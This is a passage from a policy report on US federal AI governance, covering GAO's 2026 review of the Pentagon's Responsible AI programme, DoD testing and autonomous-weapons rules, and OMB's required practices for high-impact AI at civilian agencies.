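The Pathway also left open who could make binding decisions. It gave the top role to a four-star council under CDAO, replacing a three-star steering group that had mostly advised. In FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*, Greg Allen, a former strategy director at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, asked on which issues the new council would make decisions rather than recommendations. Margaret Palmieri, then CDAO's deputy, replied in effect that the office was ready to make any decisions the deputy secretary chose to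 delegate.

### What GAO found in 2026

GAO published its review of the programme on 14 October 2026, after two years of work. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan (45%) were incomplete as of April 2026. This count gives every effort equal weight, so it cannot show whether DoD had finished the important ones first.

CDAO, the office in charge, was short of staff. A 2023 memo had authorised ten Responsible AI positions there, including an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By February 2026, CDAO had filled three. Its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. The restructuring followed an August 2025 decision to place CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Until then, CDAO had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, whose predecessor had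 signed the tenets.

The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including guidance for generative AI. Officials from four components said collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own governance structure. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter setting its duties or how often it must meet, so it could stop meeting for more than half a year without breaking any rule about meetings.

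GAO surveyed ten components between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use case. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The use cases included automatic target recognition, surveillance data processing and tactical decision aids.

GAO warned against generalising from these ten cases because they were not a representative sample. DoD had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials thought the true number was probably higher. Ten cases out of 378 would be weak evidence even if GAO had drawn them at random. The answers also came from officials involved in the projects, who had some reason to present their work favourably. The survey can show that a problem exists somewhere in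 DoD but not how common it is.

Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and four said theirs had not. The six may well represent the more careful teams, since one purpose of testing is to find risks. The other four answers are harder to interpret, because a project at an early stage might not have looked for risks yet, and an office tool might have few operational risks to find.

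Four officials said that none of their project's requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring non-compliance, because the fourth tenet calls for Responsible AI in "all applicable" requirements. An office could argue that the tenets were not applicable to its requirements, and Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were in their early stages. But offices write their requirements early in a project, and vendors have little reason to build features that the requirements leave out.

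Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. If continuous monitoring had been an enforceable requirement, each project would have needed a monitoring plan or a signed waiver, so all ten officials would probably have known whether monitoring was planned.

Some of the obstacles were outside the project teams' control. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps could not get Responsible AI tools on classified networks. The Air Force said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This lack of transparency conflicts with the principle that staff should understand how a system works, but the tenets are addressed to DoD officials and do not bind the companies. An office that wants this information has to require it in the contract.

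### Is soft guidance good enough?

There is a reasonable case for leaving all this as guidance, because AI changes quickly and a deputy secretary can usually replace a memorandum faster than the department can rewrite an instruction. Broad tenets also let each team work out what they mean for a targeting aid or a payroll tool. People responded to the tenets, too. Czyz told NPR that the people building AI at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important, although they were not rules. All ten components in GAO's survey had taken at least one step on the governance tenet. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

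These are good results for a document with no penalties, and they show that the memorandum had some effect. They are much weaker evidence about the systems themselves, because creating an oversight body in guidance, or just starting to create one, counted as a governance step. All ten components had taken such a step, but in four of them it had not yet led to project requirements aligned with the tenets.

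Speed is a weaker reason to rely on guidance than it seems. DoD could revise the guidance quickly, but it has been slow to carry it out, and 29 efforts were unfinished after about four years. Easy revision can also loosen requirements as well as tighten them. The January 2026 AI strategy, itself a memorandum, stated that Responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. DoD could instead issue a directive-type memorandum, which can bind the components immediately and expire later.

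GAO's survey cannot prove that a binding rule would have worked better, because it had no comparison group of projects under such a rule. Seven empty posts would also hamper enforcement of an instruction. The best evidence for a binding rule is still the case of the purchasing lessons, in which officials at four agencies said they had not acted because nothing required them to. That was a fairly cheap administrative task. Testing a weapon costs far more, so officials are presumably more tempted to skip it when it is optional.

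### DoD's response and the request to Congress

GAO recommended that CDAO issue a charter for the working council and address the staffing needs of its Responsible AI Division. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email. KJZZ reports that DoD had carried out neither as of 22 October, but GAO's report had been published only eight days earlier. GAO has set no completion date.

DoD's record on earlier GAO recommendations is mixed. HS Today's *GAO Tells DOD to Improve AI Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* describes how DoD agreed to all seven recommendations in a 2022 GAO report on AI strategy. DoD has since acted on some of them, and GAO is satisfied with its process for reviewing the AI strategy each year. But a recommendation to define who does what when DoD organisations collaborate on AI was still open in May 2026. A 2023 recommendation was also still open. It asked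 DoD to assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying which staff make up its AI workforce. In August 2024 DoD sent GAO a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but it provided nothing further over the next year.

GAO cannot order DoD to do any of this, so its recommendations have the same weakness as the tenets. It therefore asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and the workforce, as ExecutiveGov reports. A statute would make them mandatory, and Congress could follow up through hearings and budgets. Clearer roles and a known workforce would also clarify who has to act and who has to check. Neither recommendation covers what an AI system must score before use, so a law limited to them would leave the tenets as hard to test as they are now.

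Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in a letter of 21 September 2026 that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively, according to Military Times. Reed has separately called on Congress to provide "balanced oversight, standards, and rules of the road" for military AI.

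## Military test rules and the AI they leave out

Some of the rules Reed wants already exist. DoD has a binding manual on testing AI in realistic conditions and a binding directive on autonomous weapons. Both are much more specific than the Responsible AI tenets, but neither sets a score that a system has to reach, and the manual does not cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

### What the manual requires

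The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect in December 2024 and was a clear improvement on earlier practice. In 2023, the National Academies had described AI testing in the Department of the Air Force as ad hoc. The manual binds all DoD components and applies to every acquisition route, including the one for secret programmes.

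The work starts with a data plan, which must identify the data that developers and testers will use and document its quality, origin and limitations. The plan divides the data into four sets. The program that marks vehicles in aerial photographs learns what vehicles look like from the training set. Developers adjust the program's settings using a validation set drawn from the same population. Developers and testers share a test set so that they measure the finished model's performance on the same data.

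The fourth set is the independent test dataset, which the developers never see. It can't share any images with the other three. It must represent real operations, include conditions absent from the training data, and allow for faulty inputs. The images may be real, artificial or both. The programme manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the test organisations build and maintain the test data, and those organisations must hold back what they need for independent testing.

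This is a good defence against a vendor that tunes its product to the test, but a weaker one against a vendor that keeps submitting new versions, because the manual does not limit how many it may submit or require a stricter test for each new attempt.

Testers may next examine the model by itself, for example by tracking its accuracy and stability during training. They must then test it inside the complete system. A model that works on a developer's servers can perform worse when engineers compress it to fit a drone's small computer, so the manual requires testers to consider that effect. They must also examine the consequences of errors and any unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts interact.

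The operational test agency has to evaluate the people and the machine together. It measures, among other things, how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle. It also assesses whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it goes wrong. These last two measures come close to NSPM-11's definition of controllability, and a drill with planted faults could test both.

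Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself. Testers might corrupt the data the model learns from or try to fool the finished model with deceptive inputs.

Finally, the test organisations report their results under the general procedures in Instruction 5000.98 and a companion manual. The programme also needs a plan for monitoring the system after fielding, with criteria for when to test it again.

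The one-sentence paragraph on certifications makes the programme manager responsible for completing "required certifications" under those same general procedures. It does not create a certificate for AI or specify which certificate a target recogniser needs.

### A procedure without a pass mark

The manual distinguishes fairly clearly between requirements and options. Testers "must" include the data plan, the integrated test, the human-machine measures and the attacks on the AI. They "may" test the model alone and expand the independent test dataset over time. It is unfortunate that expanding the dataset is optional, because a test set that never grows becomes less representative as the enemy changes equipment and tactics.

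A programme's test strategy must include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", all defined in the glossary. Suppose a set of photographs contains 200 vehicles, and the software draws 220 boxes to mark them, 190 of which contain a vehicle. Its recall, the share of vehicles it finds, is 95%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is about 86%. Accuracy, the share of all its classifications that are correct, can mislead when targets are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 image squares contain a vehicle, software that never marks anything is 99% accurate.

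The definitions are useful, but the manual sets no minimum value for any of the metrics. It refers to "required performance metrics as defined during the requirements management process", which leaves the numbers to each programme. One office could require 99% recall and another 70% for the same kind of drone, and both would comply. The manual also doesn't prescribe a confidence level or a minimum number of trials.

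Test agencies do have to define "adequacy criteria", but these are standards for the test, not a pass mark for the system. One example in the manual is a measure of how much the test images differ from the training images. A test can be adequate by that measure and still show that the program is bad at finding vehicles.

DoD had a sensible reason not to set one threshold for every programme, because more errors are acceptable in a tool that predicts engine failures than in one that picks targets. It could still have required each programme to set its own threshold and confidence level before testing. The people who know the mission would still have judged the risk, but they could not have chosen the threshold after seeing the results.

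Who enforces the manual depends on the programme. DOT&E must approve any deviation for systems on its oversight list. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment enforces the manual where that office makes the programme's main acquisition decisions, and component heads are responsible for following it elsewhere. The manual sets no automatic consequence for a poor test result. Even the law on low-rate production requires the largest programmes to complete initial operational testing but not to do well in it.

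### The excluded technologies

The manual states that it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". DoD will update it when operational and live-fire test procedures for these technologies mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, which it calls the most mature area for such testing. In supervised learning, people label examples and the model learns to reproduce the labels, as in the vehicle-marking program. In reinforcement learning, a system improves through trial and error. For example, a drone might practise evasive flying in a simulator and collect points for surviving. Generative AI produces new text, images or code.

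DoD was still publishing the original text, with this exclusion, in April 2025. The manual sets no date for the update, does not define maturity, and assigns no one to decide when the procedures are mature. An office that wants to rely on the exclusion should therefore first check for a newer version.

The boundary is also unclear because the manual does not define "other advanced types of AI". Maven now combines image recognition with language models. The manual requires testers to consider every model in a system and their combined results, but does not explain what to do if one of the models is of an excluded type. Oddly, test plans must also account for "hallucinations", a failure typical of generative models.

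DoD could have applied much of the manual to chatbots in 2024 and left the metrics for later. A tester can withhold a set of planning problems from the vendor, watch ordinary staff use the model under time pressure and count how many planted errors the staff catch. There is a case for excluding chatbots from the metrics, because accuracy and recall make sense when each photograph has a correct label, but a draft operations plan has no single correct version. Ordering testers to follow a procedure that did not suit chatbots could have created false confidence in the results.

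The exclusion still allows the military to field generative AI, but it holds a chatbot to fewer test rules than an image classifier, even though the chatbot's failures are harder to predict. NSPM-11 makes this gap more important because most of the advanced models it ordered the military to adopt are generative.

The exclusion covers only the manual, so the general duties in Instruction 5000.98, including realistic tests with trained operators, still apply to these technologies. Testers have to work out for themselves what those duties mean for a language model. A weapon that uses generative AI or reinforcement learning also falls under the directive on autonomous weapons, which has no such exclusion.

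MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a newer instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that governs the use of AI to write software. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that matter for safety or security. Developers may enter non-public information only into approved generative tools that run on the department's own systems, and they must record which models and versions they used. An auditor could check most of these requirements, but they control code and data and do not establish whether a chatbot gives a planner good advice.

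The testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered by early October 2026 could fill the gap if they cover generative models and DoD makes them binding.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that finds tanks, shows them to a soldier and attacks the one the soldier chooses is semi-autonomous. If the drone chooses the tank itself, it is autonomous, even if the soldier can call off the attack.

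An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it both times. The third reviewer is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. In the directive's flow chart, a failed review leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system", which is a much clearer consequence than anything in the testing manual.

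Four kinds of weapon do not need the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects as targets and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect drones or other uncrewed vehicles, again by engaging only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects

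A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. The directive does not define "substantially". A developer who updates software every few weeks could therefore make a long series of small changes without any one of them seeming large enough to report.

At the first review, officials verify that test plans exist and that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. Before the second, testers must assess the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The reviewers check for a monitoring regime, a completed legal review and consistency with DoD's ethical principles for AI. This gives the principles an enforcement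 mechanism for these weapons that they lack elsewhere.

Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested. A separate section of the directive requires rigorous developmental and operational testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are acquired. It also requires tests after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work.

The directive does not specify how good test results must be. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare and limited. The AI must be "robust according to design requirements", so a programme that writes weak requirements faces an easier test. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but does not set an acceptable level. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must oversee the establishment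 of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive gives no deadline.

If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review at the request of one of the reviewing officials. The waiver does not cover the testing section, so the weapon would still have to go through testing. Unlike NSPM-11's waivers for suppliers, this one has no time limit, and the directive does not require anyone to publish it.

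Outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. The department was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Secrecy about how many weapons the reviewers approved, rejected or waived through is harder to justify than secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses, because the totals would seem to be of little use to an enemy.

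### The missing update

On 5 June 2026, the President signed NSPM-11, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a review every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but DoD does not appear to have published a revised version by 5 December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

A revised version could exist without being public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that DoD revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it or releasing the document, which is unclassified. The doctrine envisions a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that selected and attacked targets in this way would be autonomous and would need senior review unless exempt. Changing a few definitions in the directive could therefore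 make the new doctrine much easier or harder to carry out. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that the 90-day deadline allowed enough time to analyze the risks to US service members. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating systems that DoD had fielded in haste. DoD might have missed the deadline because it is doing this analysis, but there is no public evidence either way.

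Others want the definitions changed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The present directive covers only weapon systems, so targeting software in a command post could fall outside it even when the software has more influence than the missile over who dies.

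Congress may settle some of this first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, which has not been enacted, would write the senior review into law and add criteria for testing. Systems would need a way for people to intervene or stop them, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how they selected targets. These requirements are easier to check than "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive has not clearly defined. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, and make DOT&E, which faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, responsible for ensuring that the systems work in realistic conditions.

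DoD is reorganising the people who build and test autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants a new four-star command for uncrewed systems to begin operating by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force involved in the reorganisation is expected to handle both operational testing and deployment. If so, the people testing a drone may also be under pressure to get it to troops quickly, which will make DOT&E's independent oversight more important.

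### What the guidebooks add

Manual 5000.101 starts with operational testing. For developmental testing, DoD issued two guidebooks in 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems. Both are advisory, although an official reviewing a programme's test plan may ask why it departs from them.

CDAO has published its own testing guidance, which is also advisory. It covers topics that general software policy handles poorly, such as how to set performance criteria for a model that can give different answers to the same question, and how to describe the conditions in which a model works.

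In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether a programme office could get what it needs from all these documents. They invented two programmes and took both through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, DoD's main route for buying software. One was an AI tool that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other, included for comparison, was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the rules were vague for both, the problem would lie with the pathway in general rather than with AI.

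They rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent on five subjects: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, management after release, and human oversight. For the targeting tool, they rated it explicit on testing and partial on the other four. The documents do not specify, for instance, how accurate the labels on training data must be or how far performance may fall before the office has to retrain the model. They also don't require a record that links each release to the exact data and model behind it. Without that record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from a software bug or from training data that an enemy had corrupted. For the flight planner, existing practice was generally good enough on data, testing and traceability.

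Lugo and Davis gave testing an "explicit" rating because they counted CDAO's supplementary guidance as well as the two core instructions, on the pathway and on testing. They found the instructions "less specific" about how to decide whether an AI system is acceptable. The rating is fair as a measure of whether a diligent office can find help, but too generous as a measure of what an office has to do, because an office can ignore the guidance. Lugo and Davis also warn that an office that misses the guidance may fall back on tests designed for ordinary software.

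Only one of the two researchers, the one with defence acquisition experience, did the rating, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. Their list of governing documents also omits Manual 5000.101 and Instruction 5000.98. The manual contains binding rules on datasets and monitoring, which might have raised some of the ratings, but it sets no acceptance threshold.

### A chatbot and a drone

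Suppose a brigade wants two AI systems. One is a commercial chatbot that helps planning staff summarise reports and draft orders. The other is a small attack drone that finds armoured vehicles using a target recogniser trained on labelled images.

The chatbot is the quicker purchase. Lugo and Davis note that DoD increasingly gets generative AI through large commercial licences, so the brigade may never start an acquisition programme of its own. The chatbot is generative, so Manual 5000.101 does not apply to it, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply because a planning aid is not a weapon. The chatbot still needs security approval to run on the network. If it is part of an acquisition programme, the general duty to conduct operational testing may also apply, but there is no AI-specific procedure to follow. The brigade could test the chatbot on 50 old planning problems withheld from the vendor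 and have experienced officers grade the answers, but no AI testing rule requires it to.

The drone must go through more steps. During development, Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of the whole weapon, including its AI, and the guidebooks suggest how to do it. The programme office then has to follow Manual 5000.101. Testers assemble images that the developer has never seen, measure precision and recall, fly the drone with ordinary soldiers at the controls and try to fool the recogniser. All these tests are mandatory, but the programme sets the pass mark in its own requirements, which might specify 95% recall or might give no definite figure. A separate airworthiness process checks whether the drone can fly safely.

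If a soldier selects every target, the drone is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If the brigade later wants it to attack without a soldier selecting the target, perhaps because jamming keeps cutting the radio link, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. The programme then needs both senior approvals or a waiver, even if the recogniser has not changed.

| Rule | Planning chatbot | Drone's target recogniser |
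|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Excluded | Binding tests, with a pass mark set by the programme |
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Not a weapon, so does not apply | Binding tests of the whole weapon, with no numerical threshold |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Does not apply | Binding only if the drone selects its own targets |
| Guidebooks and CDAO guidance | Advice | Advice |

The chatbot could move from office work to targeting without anyone buying a new system. Staff who use it to summarise reports might start asking it which enemy vehicles to attack first, and then paste its answers into the target list. A person would still approve each strike, and the chatbot would still be neither a weapon under the directive nor a type of AI that the manual covers, so its advice would not have to pass a binding test.

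## Civilian agencies: required practices without a pass mark

A civilian agency that wanted to use the brigade's chatbot to help decide disability claims would have to follow more rules than the brigade does. Most of them come from memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to every executive department and agency, including DoD and the independent regulators, but does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Agencies must test, assess and monitor their riskiest AI, and stop using it if they can't comply. The memorandum does not set a result that any system must reach.

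### Which uses are high-impact

The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, on critical infrastructure, and on valuable or sensitive government property. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

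OMB presumes that 15 categories of AI use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who keeps a benefit, and hiring or firing federal employees. An official can rebut the presumption for a particular use by explaining why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior post that every agency must fill. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the explanation.

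Suppose an agency buys a tool that reads the medical records in a disability claim and recommends approving or refusing it. If claims officers usually follow the recommendation, the tool is high-impact. If it only sorts the records by date, it probably isn't. Many tools fall in between, such as one that summarises the records for an officer who then decides. The summary may be a principal basis for the decision if the officer reads nothing else, but not if the officer also reads the records. The same software can therefore be high-impact in one office and exempt in another, depending on whether staff have time to read the records.

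### The seven practices

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What OMB leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce risks | The number of trials and the pass mark |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects and costs, get an independent review, and have an official sign to accept the risk | How much risk the official may accept |
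| Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically, where feasible | How often, and how large a drop in performance requires action |
| Training | Train and assess the operators on that particular system | The score an operator must reach |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, and a fail-safe when practicable | What counts as suitable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | How fast "timely" is |
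| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use the comments | What the agency must change in response |

The testing rule sensibly accounts for vendors that keep their models secret. An agency without access to the code, model or data must find another way to test, such as querying the service and observing its answers. It may also send test data to the vendor and get the results back, but this is a weaker check because the vendor sees the data. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to make sure that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

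The missing pass mark matters more. Suppose two agencies each test a claims tool on 1,000 valid claims from past years. One tool recommends refusing 20 of them and the other 200. Both agencies can comply with the memorandum if they plan how to reduce the errors, complete the other practices and find an official willing to sign.

OMB comes closest to a threshold when it requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate. The impact assessment must also compare the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, but it may use "qualitative analysis" instead of numbers. An agency could turn that comparison into an acceptance criterion by requiring the tool to refuse no more valid claims than the agency's officers do on the same files.

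The independent review has a similar limit. The reviewer works for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. The official who decides whether to accept the risk must receive the reviewer's comments but can accept the risk despite them. OMB encourages agencies to give this decision to whoever is accountable for the results of the programme that uses the AI. That person knows the work and will answer for a failure, but is probably also the one who most wants to use the tool.

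As with DoD's testing manual, no single pass mark would suit every system, but OMB could have required each agency to set its own before testing and publish it with the result.

### Waivers, pilots and the deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. If a high-impact use did not comply by then, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. DoD's Responsible AI tenets have no comparable consequence for noncompliance.

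A Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the practices for a specific system. The officer must conclude in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows. These conditions are good, but an officer may renew a waiver any number of times.

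Pilot programmes are exempt from the required practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and should let people opt out when possible. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. The exemption could cover many AI uses, because nearly 60% of those whose stage is known are in a pilot or earlier phase, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

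M-25-21 is a fairly strong rule when judged by who must act, what they must do, who may excuse them and what happens if they fail. Its weak point is verification, because each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact, tests them, reviews its own tests and grants its own waivers. OMB can ask for the records, but the memorandum does not provide for an outside inspector. Like NSPM-11, it creates no rights that a claimant could enforce in court.

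### What agencies did in 2026

In their inventories for 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. Government Executive (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 215 of these, including a tool that summarises clinical data. The inventories leave out DoD and the intelligence agencies.

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks. However, agencies had started publishing these inventories in January, before the deadline, and a blank field could mean either that an agency skipped a practice or that it only failed to record it.

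FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives a better picture of the deadline itself. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in April. VA had filled in every risk-management field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. The deadline clearly had some effect at these two agencies.

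Other agencies were less convincing. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring and independent review were both incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not yet met every requirement. Five departments (Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services) neither answered nor posted an update. A partial government shutdown had reduced Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. The department was also using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by matching their faces or other biometric data against a database.

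Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had little sympathy for the agencies that were late. The Biden administration had introduced similar practices in March 2024, so agencies had been working on them for two years.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers the best evidence, because an outside auditor examined its files. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general reviewed five deployed high-impact AI uses that help the IRS select its workload. Two had no impact assessment, and the IRS had completed the other three assessments under older guidance. Four of the five had no documents describing how staff had tested the data.

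The staff told the inspector general that they had checked the data and considered it fit for use. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers admitted they had not made documenting the checks a priority, so the staff may well have done checks they didn't record. But without records, nobody else can confirm them. This is more worrying because the models drew on a data warehouse that, according to its own web page, users should not rely on in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

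The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. It described the systems as "currently deployed", so it apparently kept using them. M-25-21 required the agency to stop using any that did not comply, but neither of the inspector general's two recommendations was to switch them off. If stopping the systems would have disrupted tax collection, the proper step was a waiver, which would have put the reasons on record. IRS managers also said that, as of July, the Treasury had given them no guidance on implementing the memorandum.

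### Few waivers, and one very broad power

Few agencies have reported any waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had waived the independent review even though it had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant it didn't need a waiver.

At the IRS, non-compliant systems seem to have kept operating without waivers, so a low number of published waivers is weak evidence that agencies' systems meet the requirements.

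The Department of Homeland Security goes much further than OMB in what it lets its Chief AI Officer waive. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that these waivers require no independent review or notice to Congress or the public, and can last indefinitely.

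A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the seven practices. They do not cover the department's own bans, because those are not in M-25-21. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that a capable officer could always write a justification. By contrast, National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows its Chief AI Officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

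### Removing the label

An agency does not need a waiver for a use it decides is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that agencies had decided were not. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two general-purpose Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system.

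Some of these decisions are probably right, since an AI office assistant is rarely the basis for a decision about anybody's rights. Brookings also found that, among the uses it could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 85% of those with the Biden administration's equivalent label received the new one. But agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Some of the 32 help the FBI sort reports of threats or support its investigations. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

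Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 36% at Justice and 59% at VA, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The department no longer applies a high-risk label to a system that analyses border data about the parents and guardians of separated children, which it built with Palantir. The low count does not prove that the department misclassified anything, because its inventory may contain a lot of routine office software. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

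Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argues that officials would find it much easier to judge whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one. Officials would apply the simpler test more consistently, but it would also cover many trivial uses, such as a spelling checker that an officer runs on a refusal letter. OMB could exclude most of these uses by keeping the 15 categories and applying the simpler test only within them.

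The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has tried to make the existing test clearer. Under OPM's August 2026 memorandum, described in MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, using AI to summarise a job application is not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. If the official approves the AI's output without doing so, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. An auditor could check this by seeing whether officials open the applications and how long they spend on them.

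The distinction depends on agencies having enough staff to read the applications. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a person in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency that loses staff may still describe its hiring tool as low-impact when no one has time to read the applications.

### Why NIST has not supplied the numbers

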